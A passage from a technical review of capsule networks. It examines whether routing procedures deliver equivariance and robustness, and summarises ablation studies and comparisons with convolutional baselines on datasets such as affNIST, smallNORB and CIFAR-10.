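Now rotate the picture by 45 degrees. The cluster keeps its shape but lies along a diagonal, so each axis has variance (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505, and the sum becomes

$$\ln\sqrt{0.505} + \ln\sqrt{0.505} \approx -0.68$$

The votes agree as well as before, but EM routing treats them as much more scattered. With a total weight of 2, $\beta_u = 0$, $\beta_a = -3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the parent's activation falls from 0.83 to 0.16.

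The couplings change too. Before the rotation, a stray vote one unit above the mean is ten standard deviations away, and its density is about 10<sup>−22</sup> of the peak. A vote one unit to the side has 61% of the peak density. After the rotation both votes have 37%, so their densities no longer distinguish the stray vote from one that lies along the cluster. In the next pass the stray vote shifts the mean, and the parent's pose is no longer $T$ times the old one. A single pass avoids this error because its couplings are equal, though its activation still changes. A quarter-turn causes no error in either case, since it only swaps the two variances.

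How much damage rotation does in a trained network depends on the shape of the network's clusters. A round cluster is unaffected because it has the same spread in every direction. For other shapes, a parent could avoid the problem by keeping a full covariance matrix, which records how the pose numbers vary together and has a determinant of 0.01 both before and after the rotation. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (2019) measures agreement by the determinant of the inverse covariance matrix. This would solve the rotation problem if the matrix is full, but not if it is diagonal. The procedure also places priors on each parent's mean and covariance, and priors that favor particular positions or directions would break the symmetry again.

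Even with a full covariance matrix, a parent's activation depends on the object's size. Doubling the scale of the picture doubles both spreads and raises the sum of their logarithms from −2.30 to −0.92, which makes the parent less active.

### Why dynamic routing gives no guarantee

Dynamic routing has no preferred axes. Suppose every vote for parent $j$ changes from $\hat u_{j|i}$ to $Q_j\hat u_{j|i}$, where $Q_j$ is an orthogonal matrix, one that turns or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. As with the change of sign, the parent's total and output change in the same way as the votes, so the agreement stays the same:

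$$(Q_j\hat u_{j|i})\cdot(Q_jv_j) = \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

The couplings are therefore unchanged in every pass. Sabour and colleagues do not give this argument, but it shows that applying the same orthogonal transformation to every vote in their routing transforms the outputs in the same way. Peer and colleagues' change of sign is one such transformation, so what they describe as a limitation is a case of the symmetry that equivariance needs.

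CapsNet's votes need not change orthogonally when the image rotates, because its learned transformation matrices can take any values. Suppose a quarter-turn of the image changes a child capsule's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the learned matrix doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. The vote then changes from (2, 0) to (0, 1), which halves its length, whereas an orthogonal matrix would preserve it. Matrix capsules avoid this problem because the viewpoint acts on the left of the pose and the learned matrix on the right, while in CapsNet both would act on the same side.

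### Poses that form a group

*Group Equivariant Capsule Networks* (Lenssen, Fey and Libuschewski, 2018) guaranteed equivariance by requiring poses to belong to a group. A group is a set of transformations, such as the rotations of the plane, that includes the combination of any two members and the reverse of each. The learned transformation $t_{ij}$ also belongs to the group, and the vote is the combination $p_i \circ t_{ij}$.

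Their routing alternates between averaging the votes for a parent and reweighting each vote by its distance from the average. The proof needs an average $\mathcal M$ and a distance $\delta$ that satisfy

$$\mathcal M(g\circ v_1,\dots,g\circ v_n) = g\circ\mathcal M(v_1,\dots,v_n), \qquad \delta(g\circ v,\,g\circ w)=\delta(v,w)$$

for every $g$ in the group, with the weights held fixed. The average must also belong to the group and must not depend on the order of the votes.

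These conditions exclude some natural choices, such as the plain average of angles. The average of 350° and 10° is 180°. Rotating both angles by 20° should move the average to 200°, but the new angles are 10° and 30°, whose average is 20°. Lenssen and colleagues instead represent each rotation as a vector of length 1, average the vectors, and rescale the result to length 1, which works unless the vectors cancel exactly. For the distance they use the negative scalar product. Dynamic routing also measures agreement with the scalar product, but here the learned transformation must be a rotation rather than an arbitrary matrix.

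The proof goes through the passes in order. If every input pose changes from $p_i$ to $g\circ p_i$, every vote changes by $g$, and so does the first average. The distances between the votes and the average stay the same, so the weights do too, and the next average also changes by $g$. After any number of passes, the parent's pose changes by $g$. Its activation depends only on the distances, so it doesn't change.

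As in the matrix case, equal weights would satisfy the theorem. The guarantee is also little evidence that the routing assigns parts sensibly. Lenssen and colleagues compute each weight separately, so a child can support several parents or none. The final activation averages the distances of all the votes, including those that routing gave little weight.

### When the parts move to other cells

Rotating an image also moves its parts, and a convolutional capsule layer attaches its learned transformations to fixed cells of the grid. Lenssen and colleagues use a 2 × 2 block to show that this alone can destroy equivariance. The angles below are a different example of the same effect, measured counterclockwise from the right:

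| Cell | Learned turn | Pose, upright | Vote, upright | Pose, rotated 90° | Vote, rotated 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 90° | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| Top right | 0° | 90° | 90° | 270° | 270° |
| Bottom right | 270° | 180° | 90° | 270° | 180° |
| Bottom left | 270° | 180° | 90° | 90° | 0° |

In the upright image, all four votes point up. Rotating the image a quarter-turn counterclockwise should make them all point left, at 180°. Instead they point in different directions, and their average points down, because three of the four parts have moved to a cell with a different learned turn. Votes in the matrix capsules of 2018 have the same problem and would transform correctly only if each part stayed in its cell.

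Lenssen and colleagues fix this by making the learned turn depend on position relative to the parts. They rotate the cell positions back by the average of the four poses, which is 135° in the upright image and 225° in the rotated one. A small network then converts each position into a turn, so a part gets the same turn wherever the rotation has moved it.

They also avoid learning the primary poses. A standard edge filter measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, and they use the direction as the pose and the strength as the activation.

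### The price of the guarantee

Lenssen and colleagues trained their network on upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Accuracy was 99.02% on both upright and rotated digits, and the activations matched apart from numerical errors below 0.0001. At arbitrary angles, accuracy fell to 89.12%. Such rotations require recomputing the pixel values, so the input is no longer an exact rotated copy.

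The output poses at those angles were also off by an average of 16.2 degrees with a reconstruction loss and 28.3 degrees without it. A random guess would be off by 90 degrees, and averaging the local edge directions gave an error of 70.9 degrees. The capsules therefore extract orientation far better than plain averaging, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the learned turns from that of the routing.

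The main drawback is a loss of generality. A pose that is only an angle cannot describe the stroke thickness or loop size that CapsNet's 16 numbers captured. Lenssen and colleagues can combine groups, but each group needs a suitable average and distance that a network can compute efficiently. Shifts have both, but the researchers doubted that a network using them would train, because its gradients would not point towards useful shifts. Their capsules alone reached 71.9% on affNIST, below CapsNet's 79%. Pairing each capsule with an ordinary convolution and rotating its filter to match the capsule's pose raised this to 89.1%.

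*Quaternion Equivariant Capsule Networks for 3D Point Clouds* (Zhao, Birdal and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to rotations in three dimensions. The network takes a set of points on an object's surface and computes the first poses from the local shape of the surface. It represents each rotation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers. Since $q$ and $-q$ represent the same rotation, a plain average could cancel to zero, so the network uses an average that ignores the sign.

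They trained on objects from 40 categories in a single orientation. Accuracy was 74.4% on unrotated test objects and 74.1% on randomly rotated ones. DGCNN, a point-set network without this guarantee, scored 92.9% and 29.7%. The guarantee clearly helps when objects can have any orientation, but accuracy is 18.5 points lower than DGCNN's when none are rotated. The researchers attribute many of their network's errors to symmetric objects, which look the same in several orientations.

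### Equivariance from convolutions

*Building Deep Equivariant Capsule Networks* (Venkatraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma, 2019) keeps general pose vectors and uses group convolutions to guarantee equivariance. These apply each filter at every position, as an ordinary convolution does, and also in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then moves the capsule vectors to different slots in a known way, without changing the vectors themselves. Orientation is therefore place-coded, as position is in an ordinary convolution. Capsules were meant to store orientation in the pose instead, which would avoid copying filters across orientations.

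Their network, SOVNET, uses these convolutions to produce the votes. Routing takes a single pass. For each parent, it computes the cosine of the angle between every pair of votes, adds up each vote's cosines, and turns the totals into weights with a softmax. A vote that resembles many others gets a large weight.

The proof that this is equivariant relies on the routing treating every slot the same way and using only that slot's votes. A rotation that rearranges the slots therefore rearranges the weights in the same way. A second theorem states that the graph of capsules and couplings keeps its structure when the input is transformed, as a parse tree should. But the same reasoning applies when all the weights are equal, so a network can preserve its graph perfectly even if the graph doesn't show which part belongs to which object.

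The researchers also compared SOVNET with other capsule networks, including DeepCaps, a deeper design without an equivariance guarantee. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained on unrotated images and tested on images that were rotated and shifted by up to two pixels.

| Network | Unrotated | Rotated up to 30° | Rotated up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 68.3% | 55.6% | 30.9% |
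| Group equivariant capsules | 49.5% | 38.5% | 27.7% |
| DeepCaps | 76.8% | 68.0% | 35.7% |
| SOVNET | 88.3% | 47.6% | 43.5% |

With rotations of up to 30 degrees, SOVNET does worse than CapsNet, which has no guarantee of equivariance. SOVNET's guarantee covers only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Any larger rotation is within 45 degrees of such a multiple, which explains why SOVNET's accuracy falls little further. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the poor results of group equivariant capsules to poses that contain only geometry, since recognizing photographs also depends on texture. They propose that capsule networks face a trade-off between handling many transformations efficiently and representing properties that are not geometric.

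Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma returned to the problem in *Iterative collaborative routing among equivariant capsules for transformation-robust capsule networks* (2022). They proved that a new routing procedure is equivariant, then added a normalization step that gives up exact equivariance because it improved accuracy significantly. Trained and tested on CIFAR-10 images at all angles, the network reached 91.5% accuracy. An 18-layer convolutional network with group convolutions and no capsules reached 89.4%, well ahead of SOVNET's 81.8%. The 2022 network's lead over the convolutional network may come from routing, but the two architectures differ in other ways, and the published results include no version with equal weights.

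Methods without capsules also guarantee equivariance to more transformations. *Enabling equivariance for arbitrary Lie groups* (2021) presents a method for all finite-dimensional Lie groups, which are groups of smoothly varying transformations. These include the affine transformations used in affNIST.

### Learned equivariance

A network can also become approximately equivariant through training. *Capsules as viewpoint learners for human pose estimation* (2023) describes a viewpoint-equivariant matrix capsule network that locates people's joints, and tests it on familiar and unfamiliar viewpoints. Good accuracy on unfamiliar viewpoints would show that the network generalizes, which it can do without its poses changing by the right matrix. Testing equivariance directly requires transforming the input and comparing the new poses with the predicted ones, as Lenssen and colleagues did with their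 angles.

Ordinary convolutional networks can learn equivariance too. A 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, cited by Venkatraman and colleagues, found that AlexNet had learned representations equivariant to flips, rotations and changes of scale. Paik and colleagues replaced routing with equal couplings in five capsule designs, including group equivariant capsules, and found no evidence that routing had improved generalization to rotated or shifted digits.

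## 2019 to 2023: capsule networks with the routing switched off

Capsule networks differ from convolutional networks in many ways, so comparing whole networks reveals little about the effect of routing. A better control keeps the capsule network's layers, votes and loss but fixes the coupling coefficients. Sabour and colleagues did this in 2017 for single and overlapping digits by running only one routing pass, and Hinton and colleagues did it in 2018 for smallNORB. Most other claims about the benefits of routing lacked such a control until 2019.

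With $M$ parents and equal couplings, a parent's total in dynamic routing is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i W_{ij}\,u_i$$

With routing switched off, the couplings are constant, so every number in $s_j$ is a weighted sum of the child capsules' numbers with fixed weights, as in an ordinary fully connected layer. Only the squashing still acts on a capsule's numbers jointly. Comparing this layer with a routed one shows whether couplings recomputed for each image work better than constant ones.

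Researchers can fix the couplings before training to test whether routing is necessary, or fix them after training with routing to test whether the network has come to depend on it.

### Five routing procedures on a deep network

Paik and colleagues tested dynamic routing, EM routing, the procedures of Wang and Liu and of Lenssen and colleagues, and an attention-based procedure that Zhou and colleagues designed for answering questions about images. They replaced the classification layer of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, with a capsule layer and trained every version three times.

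The two controls were uniform routing and random routing, which draws a new value between 0.8 and 1.2 for each coupling on every pass. Since no coupling differs from the average by more than a fifth, random routing amounts to uniform routing with some noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Procedure | Uniform | Random | 2 passes | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
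| EM routing | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Wang and Liu | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Lenssen and colleagues | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 93.2% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 70.3% | 42.6% |

Using three passes of dynamic routing instead of uniform routing lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, many times the variation between runs. EM routing lowers it by half a point. Only Lenssen and colleagues' procedure ever beats uniform routing, and its lead of less than 0.2 points is well within the variation between its runs, about 0.8 points. When Paik and colleagues weakened the effect of agreement on the couplings in Wang and Liu's procedure, accuracy rose, approaching the uniform result as that effect approached zero.

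Paik and colleagues restarted any network that failed to learn at all. This makes whichever procedure failed most often look better than it is, and they do not say which one that was.

On smallNORB, dynamic routing scored 91.1% with three passes and 91.9% with uniform couplings, while EM routing scored 91.2% with three passes and 90.7% with uniform couplings. Scores varied by up to about a percentage point between runs, so this test could not detect a small benefit or harm from routing.

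They also tested unfamiliar rotations and positions, where routing was supposed to help most. In one test, the networks trained on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and had to recognize digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. In the other, the networks trained on centered digits and had to recognize digits placed at random on a larger canvas.

| Procedure | Rotated, uniform | Rotated, 3 passes | Shifted, uniform | Shifted, 3 passes |
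|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 61.7% | 59.1% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| EM routing | 60.4% | 52.3% | 89.4% | 88.1% |

Uniform routing outperformed all five procedures in both tests. EM routing was also less accurate at familiar angles (95.2% against 99.6%), so its deficit on rotated digits is not entirely due to the unfamiliar angles. Still, these results give no evidence that routing helps a network generalize to new rotations or positions.

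### Switching routing off after training

Paik and colleagues next trained networks on smallNORB with three passes of routing and tested them with uniform couplings. Accuracy barely changed, going from 91.1% to 91.4% for the network trained with dynamic routing and from 91.2% to 91.6% for the one trained with EM routing. The network trained with Zhou and colleagues' procedure reached only 84.0% with routing and 84.1% without it, so the procedure must have lowered accuracy during training, through the weights the network learned.

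In another experiment, Paik and colleagues trained CapsNet on MNIST for a few epochs and compared two ways of choosing a class. One picks the class capsule with the largest output before any routing, and the other picks the one that receives the largest total coupling. Both were right for 95.75% of the digits, both were wrong for 2.50%, and only one was right for the remaining 1.75%. They conclude that routing rarely changes the predicted class.

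Even rare changes can matter on MNIST, where 1.75% is seven times the error rate of a fully trained CapsNet. CapsNet also classifies by the length of the final outputs, not by total coupling, so the experiment does not directly compare its classifications before and after routing.

A similar switch did much more harm in a shallower network. To avoid routing at test time, Zhao, Kleinhans and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Inference in Capsule Networks Using Accumulated Routing Coefficients*, trained CapsNets with routing, then averaged each child's coupling to a class over the training images of that class. They used these averages for every test image. They did this with the usual softmax and with their own rule, which rescales each child's logits to between 0 and 1.

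| Couplings | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, routed | 99.28% | 90.52% | 73.65% |
| Softmax, fixed | 98.92% | 80.16% | 47.11% |
| Rescaled, routed | 99.55% | 92.07% | 75.92% |
| Rescaled, fixed | 99.43% | 91.52% | 70.33% |

The softmax version puts the averaged couplings through the softmax a second time, which flattens them all to about 0.1. The fixed softmax row therefore shows roughly how a CapsNet trained with routing performs with uniform couplings. On CIFAR-10 it loses 26.5 points, though the result varied by almost 9 points between runs.

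The datasets differ, but depth is a likely reason why Paik and colleagues saw no such loss. The features may already identify the object after 34 layers, whereas after only two the capsule layer has to do more of the identification, and a network trained with routing relies on routing to do it.

### What a deep feature extractor leaves for routing

The main weakness of Paik and colleagues' study is that its networks reach only about 91% accuracy on smallNORB, while the 2018 network reached 98.2%. Their EM network makes 8.8% errors with three routing passes, close to the 9.7% that the 2018 network made with one. Routing adds nothing in their networks, but this does not explain why it removed four-fifths of the errors in the 2018 network.

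Paik and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted smallNORB and MNIST, because they used one architecture for every dataset and cared only about relative accuracy. A bigger concern is that for three of the five procedures, including dynamic routing, they averaged ResNet's last feature map over all positions before forming capsules. Each capsule then contains some of the averaged features of the whole image, so routing has no separate parts to assign. This objection does not apply to EM routing or the procedure of Lenssen and colleagues, because they kept the positions for those two.

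They say they used a deep extractor because capsules should suit high-level concepts, whose part-whole relations are less ambiguous than those of lines and edges. They also tried an extractor of only two layers, stacks of two to five capsule layers, a reconstruction loss and pretraining on other data, and report no meaningful improvement from any of them. These checks make it less likely that a simple design change would have made routing help. But they give no numbers for these checks, and for the two-layer extractor it is unclear whether "improved" means better than uniform routing or better than the deep network.

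Paik and colleagues also shuffled the neurons into arbitrary capsules and found that this did not harm learning. If they fixed the new grouping before training, this is unsurprising, since a network that starts from random weights has no grouping to disturb. Chen and Crandall (2018), in *Generalized Capsule Networks with Trainable Routing Procedure*, tested a more drastic change on MNIST by building each capsule from several positions in one feature map, rather than from several features at one position. This is an odd way to represent the pose of a part, yet error rose only from 0.66% to 0.76%.

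### Folding the couplings into the weights

Gu and Tresp avoided most of these objections by removing routing from CapsNet itself, which has a shallow extractor. They had two theoretical reasons to expect the network to perform as well without routing.

Their first argument was based on their finding that a network can be trained with its couplings treated as constants when gradients are computed. They took this to mean that routing only identifies suitable constants. But a coupling that is constant during one backward pass can still differ from one image to the next, as it does in the networks they trained this way. The finding therefore supports training a routed network with less computation, but does not show that the network can work without routing.

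The second reason concerns the forward pass. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *P-CapsNets, a General Form of Convolutional Neural Networks*, had made the same argument. A coupling multiplies a vote, and a vote is a matrix times the child's output, so the coupling can be merged into the matrix:

$$\sum_i c_{ij}W_{ij}u_i = \sum_i W'_{ij}u_i, \qquad W'_{ij}=c_{ij}W_{ij}$$

If training can learn $W'_{ij}$ directly, the network doesn't need to compute $c_{ij}$. Chen and colleagues built a network on this principle and reached 0.32% error on MNIST with 171,000 weights and 10.0% on CIFAR-10 with 365,000, compared with 0.44% and 11.9% for the 2018 network. They also replaced the convolutional layers and reshaped the capsules, so their results show that a capsule network can do well without routing, but not what routing would have added.

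Gu and Tresp's comparison is cleaner. They trained CapsNets with full dynamic routing, the version with simplified gradients, uniform couplings, and, following Chen and Crandall, couplings learned in training and then kept the same for every image. They used five random starts for each.

| Couplings | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | 99.41 ± 0.08% | 92.12 ± 0.29% | 91.32 ± 0.19% | 74.64 ± 1.02% |
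| Dynamic routing, simplified gradients | 99.29 ± 0.09% | 91.53 ± 0.22% | 90.75 ± 0.52% | 74.26 ± 0.94% |
| Learned, same for all images | 99.55 ± 0.04% | 92.58 ± 0.10% | 92.37 ± 0.29% | 76.43 ± 1.11% |
| Uniform | 99.54 ± 0.04% | 92.53 ± 0.26% | 92.15 ± 0.29% | 76.28 ± 0.39% |

Uniform couplings beat dynamic routing on all four datasets, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Gu and Tresp attribute this to polarization. In the 2017 paper, routing had a tiny advantage on MNIST, so whether it helps or hurts on single digits apparently depends on training details.

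The last two rows are almost identical, as the algebra requires. Learned constants add nothing that the transformation matrices cannot already express.

Removing routing from a CapsNet trained with it may sharply reduce accuracy, as in the 26.5-point loss that Zhao and colleagues reported. But the CIFAR-10 column shows that a CapsNet trained without routing does at least as well as a routed one. The unrouted network also keeps other properties that people had credited to routing. When Gu and Tresp changed single numbers in its class capsules, the decoder still drew digits that varied in thickness, width or slant. The unrouted network reconstructed test images with less error than the routed one did.

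### Where the algebra stops working

The merging argument works only if $c_{ij}$ is the same for every image. Suppose a child capsule detects a small loop and produces the same output $u$ in two pictures. In the first, the loop belongs to an 8, and routing sets the child's coupling to the 8 capsule to 0.9. In the second, the loop belongs to a 0, and that coupling is 0.1. The child contributes $0.9\,Wu$ to the 8 capsule in the first picture and $0.1\,Wu$ in the second, whereas a fixed matrix $W'$ contributes $W'u$ in both. The two networks therefore compute different functions, though the difference may not matter, because other strokes can identify the digit.

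Couplings do vary in practice. In *REM*, Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) rounded the couplings of a trained CapsNet to a few levels and recorded the pattern that linked the primary capsules to the predicted class. The 10,000 MNIST test images produced 8,147 different patterns, so a strict reading of the merging argument is wrong for this network.

However, one capsule crossing a rounding boundary is enough to create a new pattern, so the count does not show that the variation is large or useful. When Renzulli and colleagues pruned 86% of the network's weights, the number of patterns per digit fell from several hundred to between 9 and 310, but accuracy stayed at about 99.56%, so most of the variety was apparently unnecessary. These networks had no decoder. In networks with a decoder, pruning hardly reduced the variety.

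Zhao and colleagues' rescaled couplings give a more direct measure of how much it helps to vary the couplings by image. Replacing couplings tailored to each image with a single informative set lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST, 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.6 on CIFAR-10. They did not retrain the weights to suit the fixed couplings, so these figures are probably upper limits on the benefit. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* later found nearly static couplings in the middle layers of deeper capsule networks and more variable ones in the last layer, which is the only layer CapsNet routes to.

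Overlapping digits should be the hardest case for constant couplings, because the same stroke can belong to different digits depending on the rest of the image. Gu and Tresp nevertheless report 95.49% accuracy without routing and 95% with it, and conclude that the network can learn implicitly to attend to the right parts.

That conflicts with the 2017 paper and with the 2021 comparison by Gu, Tresp and Hu, which both compared networks trained by the same team and found a clear advantage for routing. Gu and Tresp's 95% appears to be the rounded figure from the 2017 paper, so they were probably comparing their own network with another team's. Overlapping digits are still the exception to the pattern in the four-way table.

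### One matrix per class

The affNIST comparison has a similar flaw. Gu and Tresp's unrouted CapsNet scored 81.8% on the transformed digits after they stopped training at 99.22% accuracy on the untransformed ones, but they took the 79% for dynamic routing from the 2017 paper. Renzulli and colleagues stopped a routed CapsNet at the same point and measured 77.9%, which supports the finding that the unrouted network does better. However, their pruned network also reached 81.8% with routing, so differences of this size can have other causes. Their unpruned routed network reached 83.1% with full training.

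Gu and Tresp stopped short of calling routing useless, but asked other researchers, "What is the routing procedure really good for?" Gu (2022) went further in a doctoral thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, concluding that routing can harm robustness.

A change to the transformation matrices had a much larger effect than removing routing. Gu and Tresp made all the primary capsules share one matrix per class, so that no matrix would depend on one patch of the image. For 40 × 40 images, this replaces 5.9 million weights with 1,280. The resulting network, Aff-CapsNet, reached 93.2% on affNIST with no routing. The best earlier result they list for a network that had not trained on affNIST was 90.1%. Sharing matrices also helped when they kept dynamic routing, but training was then less stable.

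Gu and Tresp present Aff-CapsNet as a better capsule network, but the algebra suggests another description. With a shared matrix $W_j$ and equal couplings,

$$s_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i W_j u_i = W_j\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i u_i\right)$$

The network adds up all its primary capsules, wherever they are in the image, and applies one matrix per class to the sum. With CapsNet's primary capsules, the sum has eight numbers. This is pooling over the entire image, by addition instead of by taking the maximum. The network tolerates shifts, which cause much of affNIST's difficulty, because it discards the positions that capsules were designed to preserve. The 2018 network also shared matrices across positions, but it kept the positions through coordinate addition.

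Sharing a matrix across capsule types also removes the geometry. In the example of the mouth and the nose, each part needed its own matrix because each has a different relation to the face. Gu and Tresp address the objection that each local coordinate system needs its own transformation by arguing that capsules have enough dimensions for one matrix to work for all of them. That may be true for classification, but Aff-CapsNet's success is hardly evidence that fixed part-whole relations make a network robust.

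### Routing in a deeper capsule network

CapsNet is a small network, and routing might matter more in a larger one. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RobCaps* with DeepCaps, which stacks several groups of convolutional capsule layers and reaches 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained it with three passes of dynamic routing, with one pass, and with self-routing in the last layer. Self-routing, from *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (Hahn, Pyeon and Kim, 2019), does not depend on agreement between capsules.

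Marchisio and colleagues tested the networks on affNIST and on their own transformed versions of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They shifted these images by 10% to 25% of their size, rotated them by up to 20 degrees, and stretched or shrank them by up to 20%.

| DeepCaps version | affNIST | Transformed GTSRB | Transformed CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 87.60% | 84.14% | 78.66% |
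| One pass | 87.72% | 84.54% | 79.86% |
| Self-routing | 88.15% | 83.17% | 77.37% |

The one-pass network is slightly more accurate than the three-pass network throughout, though the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. On traffic signs, it was also a percentage point more accurate before the transformations, so they reduced its accuracy slightly more. These gaps are too small to show that routing does harm, but any benefit is probably small. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that when the transformation matrices link a part to the wrong class, routing amplifies the mistake along with the correct agreements.

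The capsule architecture itself seemed to help, since an ordinary convolutional network of the same depth was about as accurate on the original images but much worse on the transformed ones. But a better convolutional design, ResNet20 (a 20-layer relative of ResNet-34), reached 96.4% on affNIST, well above both DeepCaps and Aff-CapsNet. On transformed CIFAR-10 it reached 75.8%, below DeepCaps.

The one-pass network was more robust than the three-pass one to the Carlini–Wagner adversarial attack. The attack fooled the one-pass network on 74% of MNIST images and 84% of traffic signs, compared with 87% and 99% for the three-pass network. On CIFAR-10 it fooled both networks every time, but had to change the images more to fool the one-pass network. Marchisio and colleagues limited the attack to ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, so a longer attack might have closed the gaps.

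Their other attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change under a limit. Under this attack, they describe the routed network as slightly more robust on MNIST, and write that the unrouted network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 "decreases faster" as the limit rises. This contradicts their conclusion that routing does not help on harder datasets. Gu, Wu and Tresp conjecture that routing obscures the gradients an attacker follows, which could make the routed network look more robust under this attack than it is.

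## 2021: capsule networks against better convolutional baselines

Switching routing off measures what it adds to a capsule network. Whether capsule networks do better than convolutional ones is a separate question, and the answer depends on the convolutional network chosen for comparison. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu and colleagues point out that the main baseline of 2017 was a weak one, modelled on LeNet, a design from the 1990s. They repeated three of the 2017 tests (transformed digits, overlapping digits, and changes to single numbers in a capsule) with stronger baselines. They also took CapsNet apart to find out which of its components mattered, and count five that an ordinary convolutional classifier lacks:

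| Component | In CapsNet | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | separate matrices for each primary capsule | one matrix per class, shared by all primary capsules |
| Routing | dynamic routing | uniform couplings |
| Squashing | applied to capsule vectors | none |
| Loss | margin loss | cross-entropy |
| Reconstruction | decoder receives only the correct class capsule | decoder receives all class capsules, or no decoder |

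The study replaced one component at a time, left the other four unchanged, and averaged each score over five runs. The affNIST tests started from Aff-CapsNet, which already has shared matrices and no routing, while the overlapping-digit tests started from the original CapsNet.

### Average pooling on transformed digits

The new baseline for affNIST, ConvNet-Avg, keeps CapsNet's two convolutional layers and replaces everything after them. For a 40 × 40 image, these layers produce 256 feature maps of 12 × 12. Global average pooling reduces each map to its average, and a fully connected layer with 2,570 weights turns the 256 averages into scores for the ten digits. At this image size, CapsNet has 5.9 million weights in its transformation matrices and 2.2 million in its decoder.

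Gu and colleagues stopped training at 99.22% accuracy on digits that were only shifted, as in the 2017 test. ConvNet-Avg, with 5.3 million weights, then scored 94.11% on affNIST. CapsNet scored 79% with 13.5 million weights, the 2017 convolutional network scored 66%, and Aff-CapsNet scored 93.2%.

Shifting a digit moves the responses within each feature map but hardly changes their average, so averaging over the whole map helps with the large shifts in affNIST. Aff-CapsNet also in effect pools over the whole image, and much of its accuracy comes from this.

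Sabour and colleagues had used affNIST to show CapsNet's advantage over a convolutional network with max-pooling, which Hinton blamed for discarding position. The winner, ConvNet-Avg, discards position more thoroughly than max-pooling does. This does not refute Hinton's complaint, which concerned tasks that depend on the exact arrangement of large parts, whereas affNIST only requires a network to name a single digit. ConvNet-Avg also still keeps some of the arrangement, because each number in its 12 × 12 maps depends on a 17 × 17 block of pixels, which covers most of a digit. The network can therefore detect how strokes lie relative to one another within a block, and loses only the block's position.

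### Routing and squashing on affNIST

For the component tests, Gu and colleagues trained the networks without stopping early. Each row below changes one thing in Aff-CapsNet:

| Change to Aff-CapsNet | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 93.55 ± 1.47% |
| add dynamic routing | 90.07 ± 0.98% |
| separate matrices | 80.49 ± 0.34% |
| no squashing | 80.42 ± 0.39% |
| decoder receives all class capsules | 95.09 ± 0.56% |
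| no decoder | 93.49 ± 0.46% |
| cross-entropy loss | 94.67 ± 0.43% |

Performance is 3.5 points lower with routing, a gap that variation between runs would not easily explain. But Aff-CapsNet is an odd model for testing routing by agreement, because every primary capsule uses the same matrix for a class. Two votes therefore agree whenever their capsules have similar outputs, regardless of which parts the capsules represent or where those parts are. Routing then favors the capsules most similar to the rest, which has little to do with whether the parts fit together into a whole.

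With separate matrices, it is much less clear that routing hurts accuracy. The unrouted network in the table scored 80.49%, and a routed CapsNet scored 79.12% in another of the paper's experiments, where training may have stopped earlier. Renzulli and colleagues' fully trained CapsNet reached 83.1% with routing. These results provide no evidence that routing helps on affNIST, but the 3.5-point loss occurred in a network where agreement no longer has its intended meaning.

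Removing squashing does far more damage, and even training accuracy drops slightly, to 99.75%. Gu and colleagues explain that the network then has to push capsule lengths to extreme values such as 0 or 1, which is hard. But the margin loss doesn't require such extremes. Its two thresholds differ by a factor of nine, as do the corresponding vector lengths before squashing. Squashing the primary capsules may matter more, since it limits how much each one can contribute. ConvNet-Avg does well without squashing, so a network needs it only if it represents classes by vector lengths.

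In the paper's supplement, Gu and colleagues gave Aff-CapsNet one, two, eight or 32 types of primary capsule, and accuracy stayed between 92.9% and 94.0%. Increasing the number of values per capsule from 8 to 16 or 32 made no difference either. The network therefore does not need separate capsule types for separate parts to be robust to affine transformations.

### What kernel size explains

CapsNet's kernels are 9 × 9, while those of the 2017 baseline, which the paper calls ConvNet-FC because it ends in fully connected layers, are 5 × 5. Gu and colleagues trained all three designs with different kernels and measured accuracy on affNIST:

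| Kernel | CapsNet | ConvNet-FC | ConvNet-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 61.4% | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| 5 × 5 | 70.3% | 66.1% | 91.0% |
| 7 × 7 | 75.8% | 66.8% | 92.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 79.1% | – | 94.1% |
| 11 × 11 | 86.8% | – | 90.6% |

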